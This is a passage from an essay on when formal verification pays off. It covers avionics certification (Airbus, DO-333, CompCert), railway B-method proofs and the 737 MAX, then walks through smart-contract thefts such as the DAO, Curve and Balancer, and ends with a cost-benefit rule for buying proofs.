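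For example, a function might keep a commanded angle x between −30 and 30 degrees. It returns 30 if x is greater than 30, −30 if x is less than −30, and x otherwise. The postcondition includes the requirement that the output y satisfies −30 ≤ y ≤ 30. The prover works backwards and replaces y with whatever each branch returns. The first two branches give −30 ≤ 30 ≤ 30 and −30 ≤ −30 ≤ 30, which are true. The third gives −30 ≤ x ≤ 30, which is also true because the program reaches that branch only when x is neither above 30 nor below −30.

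If the programmer typed 300 instead of 30 in the first comparison, tests with inputs of 10, 500 and −500 would all pass, and they would meet the MC/DC target because they exercise every branch. A careful tester would also try 31 and find the mistake. The proof would fail without anyone thinking of 31, because "x is at most 300" does not imply "x is at most 30".

DO-178B, the version in force at the time, mentioned formal methods only briefly as a possible alternative, so Airbus had to agree its approach with the certification authorities. The proofs were about the source code, whereas the tests had run on the executable code, so Airbus also analysed the compiler's output to check that the proved properties still held there. The high-level requirements stayed in ordinary language, and Airbus kept testing whether the functions worked together. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less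 effort than unit testing, even with the extra analysis. Much of the saving came in maintenance, because a tool can rerun the proofs after each change. Airbus later used unit proof for parts of the A350 and the A400M military transport.

Two other early tools dealt with time and memory. Flight software runs its tasks in a fixed order, and each task must finish within its time slot. Engineers once found the longest running time by measurement and analysis, but modern processors work on several instructions at once and keep copies of recent data, so a task's time depends on what ran before. aiT uses a model of the processor to compute a time that no run can exceed. Stackanalyzer computes a similar limit for the memory each task uses for temporary data. Both use abstract interpretation, so their limits are safe but can be higher than necessary.

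Astrée, which checks code for run-time errors such as overflows and division by zero, came later. In 2009 Souyris, Wiels and colleagues reported in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Astrée could analyse 500,000 lines of the control software that Airbus generates automatically from diagrams.

Souyris and colleagues, three of whom worked at Airbus, wrote that the company had so far introduced only formal techniques that earned certification credit, a regulator's agreement to accept one kind of evidence in place of another. To get the credit, Airbus first had to qualify each tool by running it on a representative set of cases and showing that it gave the expected results. Astrée may be a partial exception, because in 2018 Brahmi and colleagues listed aiT and Stackanalyzer among the tools in use for credit but wrote that Airbus used Astrée "prior to certification".

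The same paper reports that these tools had saved little across the company. Each one needed inputs prepared by hand, because most designs were still informal. Airbus therefore built a process in which designers write every low-level requirement in a formal language. Tools then generate either a contract to prove or the framework for a test, so engineers can choose proof or testing for each function. On a small example from real software, tools generated about 80% of the design, code and verification data. About 90% of the code was suitable for unit proof, and about 90% of those proofs ran automatically once people had supplied the loop invariants. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Brahmi and colleagues expected a 50% cut on the first two projects but had no firm measurements yet.

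### What Dassault saved

Dassault Aviation tried proof on a different problem. Its Falcon business jets use flight-control software that tools generate from a graphical model, in units of about 50,000 lines. Engineers had to show that a few hundred internal assumptions, mostly ranges of numbers, held even with abnormal inputs. Tests for this were costly and inconclusive, so they had argued it by hand, which took about a person-month per release.

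From 2004 a Dassault group experimented with doing this by machine. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assumptions, and a program prover proved the rest. An expert needed about a person-month to set up the analysis and add a few extra assumptions the tools required. After that, the engineers who check the model could rerun it themselves. By Moy and Ledinot's figures, Dassault saved no labor on a single release and about a person-month on each later one, until a large change to the algorithms meant it needed the expert again.

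This saving is modest and depends on the software having many releases, but it is one of the few that anyone has measured. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) points out that the benefits of verification are hard to count because, when engineers find and correct a bug, no failure follows that anyone could put a price on.

### The rule that followed

After several years of revision, the committees that maintain DO-178 published version C in late 2011, with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. By then Airbus had been replacing unit tests with proofs for nine years, and DO-333 includes Airbus's work on the A380 as an example. An Airbus engineer, Hervé Delseny, was in the group that drafted the supplement. Industry had also asked for clearer rules on the credit that a qualified tool earns, according to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012).

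The supplement allows model checking, abstract interpretation, and deductive methods such as theorem proving, but only if they are sound, meaning that they never declare a property true when it may be false. A manufacturer can use them instead of reviews at every stage from requirements to source code, and instead of tests to show that the executable code meets its low-level requirements for normal and abnormal inputs.

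Test coverage makes no sense for a proof, since nothing runs. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, explain how the drafting group replaced it. They asked what coverage was meant to detect and turned the answer into four things that a manufacturer must show:

| What the manufacturer must show | How Airbus did so for unit proof |
|---|---|
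| Each requirement holds in every case, and every assumption in the proof is justified | Proved each property and verified each assumption |
| The requirements are complete: they fix an output for every input and name the inputs for every output | Let the prover check that the contracts covered all inputs, then reviewed them by hand |
| Outputs depend only on the data that the design intends | Compared the data flows in the code with those in the design |
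| No code lacks a requirement | Searched by hand for code that can never run |

The second row guards against contracts that are too weak, like the bank's rule, which a function could satisfy by rejecting every request. Similarly, a function that always returns 0 would satisfy a contract for the angle function that requires only that y lie between −30 and 30. Completeness in this sense covers only the inputs and outputs that somebody has listed. Moy and Ledinot note that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements.

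For the proof to apply to the aircraft, a reviewer must also confirm that the formal version of a requirement is at least as strict as the sentence it came from. If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer must show that the property still holds in the compiled code. Testing is still mandatory, because only a run on the real computer shows whether the software and hardware work together. These rules assume that people wrote the low-level requirements, which is one reason they fit a component learned from data so badly.

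Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, wrote that no certification project had acknowledged using the supplement in the five years after its adoption. Moy, who worked for AdaCore, a company that sells a proof tool, blamed the lack of agreement on how to apply it. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* explains that the agency expected manufacturers to need more guidance than the supplement gave, so in 2012 it paid Boeing and Rockwell Collins to work through three example certifications. Airbus had both the expertise and an understanding with its regulators before 2011. For a company without them, testing was expensive but familiar, and a proof that the regulator rejected late in a project would have cost more than it saved.

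### Credit for a compiler

The condition about compilation meant giving up speed. Compilers can make programs faster by removing and rearranging instructions, but Airbus had switched these optimisations off for its flight-control software. That software consists of thousands of diagrams built from a small library of symbols, such as an addition or a filter. Optimisation makes the instructions for a symbol depend on its neighbours. Without it, the compiler translates each symbol into nearly the same instructions every time, so engineers can check each pattern once.

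The verified compiler CompCert offered an alternative, because its proof guarantees that the executable code behaves as the source code prescribes. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues (2012), in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, tested it on about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight-control program. The longest possible running time fell by 10.6% per task on average, and the code became 13.8% smaller. The baseline was a compiler with its optimisations turned off, so the comparison measures how much the old way of producing evidence had slowed the code, not how well CompCert optimises.

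CompCert also completes a set of tools that cover one another's assumptions. Its proof holds only if the source program contains no undefined operations, such as reading beyond the end of an array, and Astrée can show that there are none. Astrée also checks that arithmetic never overflows, which the program prover that Airbus adopted after Caveat assumes. According to Urban and Miné, what the other tools establish about the C program can therefore be assumed to hold for the code that runs on the aircraft.

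Regulators took a long time to give credit for this. The first public version of CompCert came out in March 2008, and Airbus was already considering certified compilation in 2009. In early 2026 CompCert was qualified for a new multi-function computer on the ATR 42 and 72, regional turboprops from a joint venture half-owned by Airbus. This was the first time a manufacturer could claim credit under DO-178C for using a particular compiler. According to CompCert's project page, the qualification was "a huge effort" by AbsInt, the company that sells the compiler, with guidance from Airbus.

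The credit is for showing that properties of the source code also hold for the executable code. According to AbsInt's announcement, reproduced in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, proofs about the source can therefore replace some tests of the executable code against its low-level requirements. The software must still be tested.

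The nuclear industry had accepted the compiler earlier. Leroy and Blazy (2018) describe how CompCert earned credit in a safety-critical product from the engine maker MTU, and AbsInt says CompCert has qualified under IEC 60880, the standard for the most critical software in nuclear plants. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use in a reactor control system whose developers strictly avoid the extensions that the proof does not cover.

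### Railways and smart cards

In railways, the customer insisted on formal verification. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, had struggled with an automatic speed control system, and in 1993 it decided to promote the B method for its first driverless line. In the B method, engineers start with an abstract description of what the software must do and replace it step by step with more detailed versions, until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code. At each step they prove that the new version still satisfies the previous one, so they prove the software correct as they build it.

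Line 14 opened in October 1998 with 86,000 lines of code generated in this way. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) report in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that nobody has found a bug in it, in testing or in operation, since the engineers completed the proof. They work for ClearSy, which develops the tools for the B method, so they have an interest in the claim. For a typical automatic pilot, which must trigger the emergency brake if a train goes too fast, they report that the proof breaks down into 23,000 separate statements. The tool proves 83% of these by itself, and unit and integration tests almost disappear.

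Alstom and Siemens, which supply a large part of the world market, adopted the method and reuse their models from one metro to the next. Alstom's system now runs on more than 100 metros. As with Dassault's releases, repeated use makes the initial work worthwhile.

Lecomte and colleagues conclude from 25 years of selling formal methods that companies adopt them only because a standard or a customer requires it, or because they make some task about ten times faster. For example, people used to take more than six months to check some 100,000 items of railway data, such as signal positions, against 1,000 rules. A tool now does it in minutes once somebody has formalised the rules.

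Lecomte and colleagues give the example of the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as smart cards at seven levels of assurance. Version 2.3 required formal methods from level 5+ upwards, and version 3.1 raised the threshold to 6+. Manufacturers whose customers accepted 5+ no longer needed formal methods, and Lecomte and colleagues write that the change reduced demand for them. They give no number of certificates, so the size of the drop is unclear, but they report that smart-card certifications with the B method continued at 6+ in Europe.

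In a project with the chip maker STMicroelectronics, where nobody required a proof, engineers built a proven path from a chip's specification to its circuit description. The circuit passed the product's tests, but the work took up to 190 rounds of modelling and ClearSy's best people, and nobody bought the technology.

### The 737 MAX

If manufacturers produce whatever evidence the rules credit, they may be producing the wrong kind. DO-178 is about whether code meets its requirements, but Moy and Ledinot observed in 2013 that errors in software in service tend to be in the requirements themselves. The Boeing 737 MAX is the most serious example.

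Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor reading indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots corrected it each time until they lost control. The crash killed 189 people. In March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157.

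The software met its requirements, so a unit proof would have succeeded, as would every test that DO-178 demands at level A. The mistakes were in the design and the safety assessment. Boeing relied on one sensor and assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation within seconds and counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had not considered how the other alarms set off by the same fault would affect the pilots. By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion, nearly forty times Intel's charge for the Pentium.

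The proofs may still have been worth the money, because software that deviates from its requirements can also crash an aircraft, and the clean record that Moy and Ledinot cite suggests that the work on implementation is effective. But Boeing bore most of an enormous loss, and the evidence it had paid for still did not address the flaw. Bearing a large share of the loss gives a company a reason to look for errors, but not the knowledge of where to look.

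Proof might have helped at the level of requirements. Brown and colleagues argue that writing requirements formally forces engineers to ask questions they would otherwise postpone. Someone might then have written down the rule "no single faulty sensor can push the nose down as far as it will go", which a model checker would have refuted immediately. However, engineers who believed that pilots would intervene could have included that assumption in the model, and the proof would then have succeeded. DO-333 requires manufacturers to justify their assumptions, but evidence about how pilots react has to come from experiments with pilots.

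Some railway customers do pay for proofs about whole systems. For the New York subway's line 7, ClearSy's engineers formalised the argument that the signalling was safe, including the operating procedures for staff. Such a proof cannot establish that staff will follow the procedures, but each assumption appears in a model of one or two pages that a non-expert can read and dispute.

Boeing repaired MCAS by changing its requirements. The system now compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law directing the FAA to make manufacturers use realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond.

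## Theft from smart contracts and the market for proofs

Smart contracts do not have to be certified. A developer can publish one on Ethereum in minutes, and strangers can put money into it the same day. Developers still buy proofs because thieves search every contract that holds money for mistakes. Since the first large theft in 2016, this demand has created specialised companies, attracted venture capital and led to several free tools. But most of the money stolen in 2026 was taken in ways that a proof about a contract does not cover.

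### Why theft is so direct

A blockchain is a record of who owns what, kept by thousands of independent computers that all follow the same rules. Ethereum's record also contains programs, called smart contracts. Each has an address and can own ether (Ethereum's currency) and tokens that other programs define. Developers have used smart contracts to build exchanges, lenders and investment funds. They call these services protocols and the field decentralised finance, or DeFi.

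A smart contract holds money, so a thief who finds a bug in it can take the money directly. Anyone can read the compiled code, rehearse an attack on a private copy and then call the real contract. Once the network has recorded a transaction, no bank can reverse it, and the victims know the thief only as an address. Developers often cannot repair the contract because its code is fixed at publication. Many contracts include a way to replace the code or change the settings, but whoever controls that mechanism can also take the money.

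The Pentium error did little harm to most users, but a contract can lose everything it holds within minutes of the first attack.

### The DAO theft, call by call

In spring 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of ether into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as an Ethereum contract and had no managers. On 17 June an attacker took out about 3.6 million ether, usually valued at $50 million to $60 million. The attack went through the function for leaving the fund and took some preparation, but a simple withdrawal function can show the fault:

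1. Look up the caller's recorded deposit, d.
2. Send d to the caller.
3. Set the caller's recorded deposit to 0.

This works for an ordinary customer. But the caller can also be a contract, and when a contract receives ether, its code can run before the sender's code continues. The attacker writes a contract that responds to each payment by calling the withdrawal function again. Suppose the fund holds 30 ether, of which 10 belong to the attacker and 20 to other people.

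| Event | Fund holds | Attacker's recorded deposit | Paid to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| First call looks up 10 and sends 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The payment triggers a second call, which looks up 10 and sends 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The payment triggers a third call, which looks up 10 and sends 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| The attacker stops calling, and the third call sets the record to 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
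| The second and first calls also set the record to 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The attacker deposited 10 and withdrew 30. Programmers call this re-entrancy because the attacker enters the function again before the first call has finished.

The DAO's investors got their ether back. The fund's rules kept the stolen ether locked for several weeks, and in July 2016 most of the network's operators installed new software that moved it to a contract from which investors could withdraw. A minority refused and continued the old record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Ethereum's operators have not reversed any later theft this way.

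### The invariant and the counterexample

Like the bank, the fund must never owe more than it holds. Let H be the ether the fund holds, A the attacker's recorded deposit and V the recorded deposits of everyone else. This invariant is then H ≥ A + V. In the example it is true at the start, since 30 ≥ 10 + 20, and false at the end, since the fund holds 0 and still owes 20.

An automatic prover looks for such a failure by turning the code and the rule into a list of conditions and asking a solver whether any numbers meet all of them. For one withdrawal inside another, the conditions are:

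- H ≥ A + V, so the rule is true at the start.
- H ≥ A and H − A ≥ A, so the fund can make both payments.
- H − 2A < V, so the rule is false at the end, when the attacker's record is 0.

The solver might return H = 2, A = 1, V = 1. The fund then pays out both of its coins and still owes one. A tool can translate this solution back into a sequence of calls that an engineer can replay.

The prover finds this fault only if it assumes that a payment to an unknown contract may trigger any further call. If an engineer sets the prover to assume that payments have no side effects, the faulty function passes, because a single uninterrupted withdrawal lowers both sides of the rule by A.

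The usual repair is to swap steps 2 and 3, so that the fund sets the record to 0 before it sends the money. At the moment of payment, the fund then holds H − A and owes V, and H − A ≥ V follows from the rule at the start. Any call the attacker makes during the payment therefore begins with the rule true. Every call that begins with the rule true also ends with it true, so the rule holds through any number of nested calls, and the solver finds no numbers that break it.

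### Who paid for the tools

Foundations were the first to pay for proofs. The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind much of Ethereum's development, funded the verifier in the Solidity compiler and commissioned proofs for the contract that would collect deposits for Ethereum's new security system. In 2020 Daejun Park, Yi Zhang and Grigore Roşu reported that they had found several critical issues during this work. Some came from hidden bugs in the compiler for Vyper, the other main contract language. They could find these because they had verified the compiled code, which is what Ethereum runs.

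Protocols pay for verification from their treasuries, which collect fees and hold the protocol's own tokens. Token holders vote on the spending. In 2022, token holders of Aave, a large lender, approved a grant to Certora. Token holders do not own the deposits, but a theft can drive depositors away and lower the tokens' value.

In May 2022 Certora raised $36 million in venture capital in a round led by Jump Crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a trading firm. Jump Crypto's *Scaling Smart Contract Security* (2022) explains the investment by arguing that audits were too slow and missed too much. It reports that 30% of the code exploits in 2021 hit platforms that had been audited within the previous year. For attacks with flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within one transaction, the figure was 73%. These percentages don't measure how well audits work, because they leave out the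 audited platforms that weren't exploited. The stronger evidence was a single case in which Certora's prover found a rare sequence of events that could bankrupt the exchange Balancer, after two respected firms had audited the code.

Jump also had a reason to invest in verification that it didn't mention in its announcement. In February 2022 a thief took about $320 million from Wormhole, a link between blockchains whose developer Jump had bought. Jump replaced the whole sum, so it knew from experience how much a contract bug could cost.

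In February 2025 Certora made its prover free and published the source code. Certora (2025) explained that projects were spending millions on audits, which kept out anyone without large funds. By then its customers had written more than 70,000 rules, and the contracts they covered had held over $100 billion. The announcement lists bugs that the prover had caught, including a rounding error in a widely used mathematics library. Using the prover still requires people who can write good rules, and Certora continues to work for protocols as a reviewer.

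Other tools are free too. They differ mainly in what the engineer has to write:

| Tool and maker | What the engineer writes | What a successful run establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Certora Prover | Rules in a special language | The compiled contract obeys the rules for all inputs, given the engineer's simplifications |
| SMTChecker, part of the Solidity compiler | Assertions inside the source code | No assertion can fail |
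| Halmos, from the venture firm a16z | Ordinary tests with the input values left open | The tests pass for every input, with loops up to a chosen length |
| KEVM, from the company Runtime Verification | A specification and, often, loop invariants | The compiled contract meets the specification under a full mathematical definition of Ethereum's machine |

The Certora Prover passes its verification conditions to general-purpose solvers such as Microsoft's Z3. Jump Crypto notes that a solver can fail even on tiny programs, so Certora puts much of its engineering into simplifying the conditions first.

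### The Vyper lock

Some functions cannot use the simple repair for re-entrancy because they need the result of an outside call before they can update their records. These functions need a lock instead. The function checks that the lock is open, closes it, does its work and opens it again. Any call that arrives while the lock is closed fails.

The Vyper language has such a lock built in. A programmer writes the lock's name above a function, and the compiler reserves a place for the lock in the contract's storage. Functions marked with the same lock name are supposed to share one place, so that nobody can make a deposit halfway through a withdrawal.

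Vyper's post-mortem traces the failure to 2021, when the developers were rewriting the part of the compiler that assigns storage slots. They had to withdraw two faulty releases in a row, one of which made the lock in an investment contract share a slot with the management fee. The next release, on 21 July 2021, fixed that but also dropped the lines that checked whether a lock of the same name already had a slot, so every function got its own lock. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* shows the result in compiled code, where the deposit function checks slot 0 and the withdrawal function checks slot 2.

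Vyper's tests did not catch the mistake because none of them tried to enter one function from inside another. The developers corrected the compiler in a release on 30 November 2021 and added the missing test, but one of them had described the fault as a waste of storage. Contracts already in use kept the broken lock, because a new compiler does not change them. Nobody warned their owners, because nobody realised the contracts were exposed.

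On 30 July 2023 attackers used the flaw against several pools at Curve, an exchange. In a pool, depositors put in money and receive shares, and other people trade against the money. The attack can be shown with a simplified pool that holds 100 ether and has issued 100 shares, 50 of them to the attacker:

1. The attacker cashes in 50 shares. The pool sends 50 ether, but it has not yet reduced its count of shares.
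2. The payment triggers the attacker's code, which deposits the 50 ether again. The broken lock lets this call through.
3. The pool now holds 50 ether against a recorded 100 shares, so it prices a share at half an ether and issues 100 new ones.
4. The withdrawal finishes and cancels the original 50 shares.

The pool again holds 100 ether, but the attacker now owns 100 of the 150 shares, worth about 67 ether. The other depositors have lost about 17 of their 50 ether. With a working lock, step 2 would have failed.

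The attackers took more than $60 million from Curve's older pools and other projects. The compiler's developers had made the mistake, but the projects and their depositors lost the money. The developers first planned an audit contest, bug bounties for every version of the compiler, and reviews by several firms. They also planned a written specification of the language, which a proof about the compiler would need.

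*London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) reports that Charles Cooper, who leads Vyper, had introduced the flaw himself. After the attack, Ramana Kumar offered to help prove the compiler correct. Kumar, who three years later published the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, had already co-created CakeML, a compiler proved correct down to the machine instructions. Their collaboration became the proof company Sequent, which announced its first funding in November 2026.

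Sequent's tool, Alan, takes rules in plain language and uses AI to search for proofs. HOL4, a descendant of the prover that Mike Gordon built in the 1980s, checks every step. Curve is the first paying customer. For one type of Curve pool, Alan has proved an upper limit on what any one user can extract from the depositors through any possible sequence of actions. How much this protects depositors depends on how low the limit is. Curve can prove the rule again each time it changes the pool's code, much as Airbus and Dassault rerun their proofs after each release.

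Curve paid for proof after a costly failure, as Intel did. But Intel formed its research group within months, while Curve's purchase became public more than three years after the theft, and Sequent's $2.2 million is far less than the sum stolen. Curve also bought a proof about its own pools, although the mistake was in a compiler that many projects shared. Proofs about the compiler are harder to fund because each project that uses it bears only part of the possible loss.

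### Balancer and the properties nobody proved

Balancer had audits, bug bounties and proofs from Certora, but on 3 November 2025 attackers stole from its version 2 pools on nine blockchains. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses at over $125 million, including those of projects that had copied the code. About $45 million of that was reportedly recovered.

The flaw was a rounding error. When a customer asked for an amount of a token, the pool converted that amount to a common unit and rounded down, so it charged slightly too little. Suppose the conversion multiplies by 1.1. A customer who takes 1,000,009 units takes 1,100,009.9 in the common unit and pays for 1,100,009, an error of less than one part in a million. A customer who takes 9 units takes 9.9 and pays for 9, which is about 9% too little. A comment in the code said the effect should be minimal, which was true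 for trades of normal size.

Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains how the attackers made the amounts small. The affected pools also let users trade the pool's own shares, and a trader could owe shares to Balancer during a transaction. The attackers traded shares they did not have for nearly all the tokens in a pool. They then made tiny swaps, underpaying each time, which lowered the pool's calculated value and therefore the share price. Finally, they bought the shares they owed at the reduced price and kept the difference.

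In 2022 Certora had proved two properties of these pools:

- The shares that users hold never add up to more than the pool's total number of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without adding to the pool's assets.

Both stayed true throughout the theft. Suppose a pool has 100 shares and 1,000 tokens, and underpriced swaps remove 500 of the tokens. There are still 100 shares, and nobody has created new ones, but each is worth half as much as before.

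Certora names two other properties that would have exposed the flaw. A trader who swaps one token for another and back should never end up with more than they started with, and no operation should lower the value of a share. Certora says it routinely proves properties of this kind for other protocols. But the 2022 proofs also used simplified versions of the pool's pricing formulas, which Certora concedes can hide small rounding errors, so even a proof of the right property might have succeeded on the faulty code.

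Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) recounts that the auditing firm reported the rounding problem in a related type of pool in October 2021, but listed it with "undetermined severity" because it could not tell whether anyone could exploit it. In September 2022 the firm reviewed the type of pool that was later robbed, but the agreed scope excluded the mathematics library. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) point out that OpenZeppelin had reviewed only earlier versions, from before the flaw was introduced.

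Eight months before the theft, Certora had listed Balancer among the projects its prover had secured. Depositors could not tell from that list which properties the proofs covered. The 737 MAX's software similarly met requirements that omitted the dangerous case, but a safety assessment was supposed to cover more than the code. Depositors in a smart contract rely on whatever rules the developer and the verifier thought to write down.

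The exchange's version 3 was not affected. Its designers set a rounding direction for every calculation. Certora proved the rule about swapping back and forth, but only for a simplified pool, because the real one was too complex for the prover. Certora covered the remaining cases with tests.

### Keys, bridges and settings

On 1 April 2026 thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Fortune (2026) reports that they seized the powers of Drift's Security Council, the group that administers the protocol. A change needed signatures from several members, and the attackers obtained enough by deception. They also used a Solana feature that keeps signed transactions from expiring, so they could collect approvals and use them later. According to the company's statement, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), they then added a malicious asset and removed every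 withdrawal limit.

The contract followed its rules, which let administrators change the limits. A proof that only administrators could change them would have succeeded. A stricter rule, such as a two-day delay before any change takes effect, is just as easy to state and prove, and it would have given Drift time to react. Trail of Bits recommends such delays, along with limits on how fast money can leave.

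Kelp DAO lost about $292 million later that month from a bridge, a service that lets people use a token on a blockchain other than its own. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Kelp DAO bridge hacked for $292 million* (2026) explains that the bridge locks the original tokens in a contract while their owners use copies elsewhere. A contract on one blockchain cannot read data from another, so it relies on outside computers to report what happened there.

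Merkle Science's *Hack Track* describes a theft from Kelp's bridge, which Kelp had set to release tokens on the approval of a single verifier. Attackers took over two of the computers that supplied the verifier with data and flooded a third with traffic, so that the verifier switched to the two they controlled. The verifier then approved a message about a transfer that had never taken place, and the bridge released 116,500 tokens. The contract correctly released tokens for an approved message, and only a different setting or better-protected computers would have prevented the theft.

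Kelp froze its contracts 46 minutes later and blocked two further attempts, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million*. The security council of another blockchain, Arbitrum, froze about $71 million of the stolen funds. Holders of the copies had tokens that might have no backing, and Aave, which had accepted the token as collateral for loans, said it would look for ways to cover the resulting deficit.

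In the largest theft, in October 2026, attackers took $6.34 billion from Binance, an exchange that holds coins for its customers, without exploiting a flaw in a contract. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how an engineer downloaded malicious code during a fake job interview. The attackers moved from that device to others and finally used the company's own service for authorising transfers. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion.

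Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026) reports totals that Immunefi, a company that runs bug bounties, took from the data service DefiLlama. The Binance theft dominates those for 2026. The largest cases give a minimum for each cause in 2025:

| | January to November 2025 | January to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total stolen | $2.69 billion | $8.84 billion |
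| Incidents | 134 | 377 |
| Median loss | $811,000 | About $400,000 |
| Stolen through keys and infrastructure | At least $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit alone | About $7.3 billion, of which Binance lost over $6.3 billion |
| Stolen through flaws in contracts | At least $350 million, from the exchanges Cetus and Balancer | About 5% of the total, or $440 million |

Contract flaws caused about half of the incidents in 2026 but very little of the loss. Excluding Binance, their share of the loss rises only to about 17%. The dollar amount lost to them may not have fallen since 2025, so the low share is not evidence that contracts have become safer. Immunefi attributes much of the rise in discovered flaws to AI. More incidents with a lower median loss would fit attackers searching through many small contracts.

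Figures from the security firm CertiK for November 2026 show the same pattern. Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, reports that 34 exploits cost $21.5 million, an average of about $632,000, while 11 wallet compromises cost $207.6 million, an average of $18.9 million. One of the 11 must be the theft of $133 million from a French bank, whose attackers used cryptocurrency only to move the money out. Without that theft, the average wallet compromise still cost about twelve times as much as the average exploit.

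### Audits, bounties and contests

Protocol developers can buy several protections against theft besides proof. The standard one is an audit, in which specialists read the code for a few weeks and report what they find. Developers usually want an audit before launch, and it doesn't require a formal specification. But auditors review only one version of the code and only the parts within the agreed scope, as happened at Balancer.

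A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw in code already in use. It costs little until somebody finds a flaw. Basis Desk reports that projects paid $13.7 million for critical flaws through Immunefi between January and November 2026, against $6.1 million in the same months of 2025. The number of researchers who earned a reward rose from 107 to 207. In November they found 37 critical flaws, up from six a year earlier, and 19 of those put users' money directly at risk.

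Bounty payments come to about 3% of what thieves took through contract flaws in the same period. Bounties are so cheap partly because the finder can demonstrate the theft on a private copy of the blockchain, which makes a report easy to judge. However, a researcher who finds a flaw can often steal far more than the reward.

In an audit contest, many researchers compete for a fixed prize over a limited time. In November 2026, a contest for the protocol Plether drew 310 researchers, who reported 18 critical flaws. Another contest, for an upgrade of the blockchain Base, received more than 2,500 submissions, and reviewers had to read them all.

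The closest competitor to proof is fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a contract on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks an invariant after each run. Engineers can give it an invariant without first simplifying the code to suit a prover. Trail of Bits, which makes two fuzzers, calls fuzzing the most effective technique for testing such invariants and recommends proof as a further guarantee. It also suggests fuzzing the parts that the proof had to simplify.

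This advice fits the Balancer case, where the simplified formulas contained the flaw. But a fuzzer needs the right invariant as much as a prover does, and it may also need luck, since the theft worked only in a nearly empty pool and over many swaps. In 2021 Trail of Bits used a fuzzer to find several similar rounding errors in Balancer's code and recommended that Balancer fuzz the rounding of every calculation, but the flaw behind the theft stayed in the code for another four years.

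## When a possible loss pays for proof

Intel turned to proof after a recall, Airbus to save on certification and Curve after a theft. Their circumstances still had a good deal in common:

- The buyer stood to lose money without the evidence. Intel had just paid for a recall, Airbus could not sell an aircraft without a certificate, and another theft could have driven away Curve's depositors.
- Engineers could write the requirement down exactly, as a standard for arithmetic, a contract for one function or a limit on what a user can take out.
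- Usable tools already existed, because other people had paid for the research.
- The buyer could reuse the work on the next chip, the next software release or the next version of a pool.

Without an exact requirement and a working tool there is nothing to buy. Where both exist, the decision comes down to money.

### A rule for the buyer

A party gains by buying a tool when

s × (p0 − p1) × L + g > C

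The terms have these meanings:

- L is the total loss if the failure happens, whoever bears it.
- s is the buyer's loss share, the part of L that falls on the buyer.
- p0 and p1 are the chances of the failure without and with the tool. Both already allow for everything else the buyer does, such as testing.
- g is the value of certification credit or market access, which the buyer gets even if nothing would have failed.
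- C is the cost of the tool, including the engineers' time.

The rule condenses standard economic reasoning about externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. No single paper states it in this form. Nobody has measured the probabilities for any of the three industries, so all the numbers in this table are invented to show how the terms interact.

| | Chip maker | Aircraft maker | Contract owner |
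|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, L | $500 million | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Buyer's loss share, s | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of loss without proof, p0 | 10% | 0.10% | 15% |
| Chance of loss with proof, p1 | 1% | 0.09% | 5% |
| Expected saving, s × (p0 − p1) × L | $40.5 million | $1.8 million | $2 million |
| Credit or market access, g | 0 | $12 million | $0.1 million |
| Cost, C | $15 million | $8 million | $0.5 million |
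| Smallest loss share at which the buyer still gains | 33% | 0% | 4% |

The chip maker spends $15 million on proof because a large loss would fall on the company itself. If its customers had to bear more than two thirds of that loss, it would not buy the proof.

Most of the aircraft maker's gain from the proof comes from the certification credit. Its tests already catch nearly everything, so the proof hardly changes the chance of a crash, and a saving of $1.8 million would not cover the proof's cost. The tests that the credit lets it skip would cost more than the proof, so the proof would pay for itself even if the maker bore none of the loss from a crash.

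The contract owner bears only a fifth of the loss, but thieves make that loss likely, and a proof removes much of the risk. The remaining 5% accounts for stolen keys and other thefts that a proof about the contract does not cover.

### Changing one term at a time

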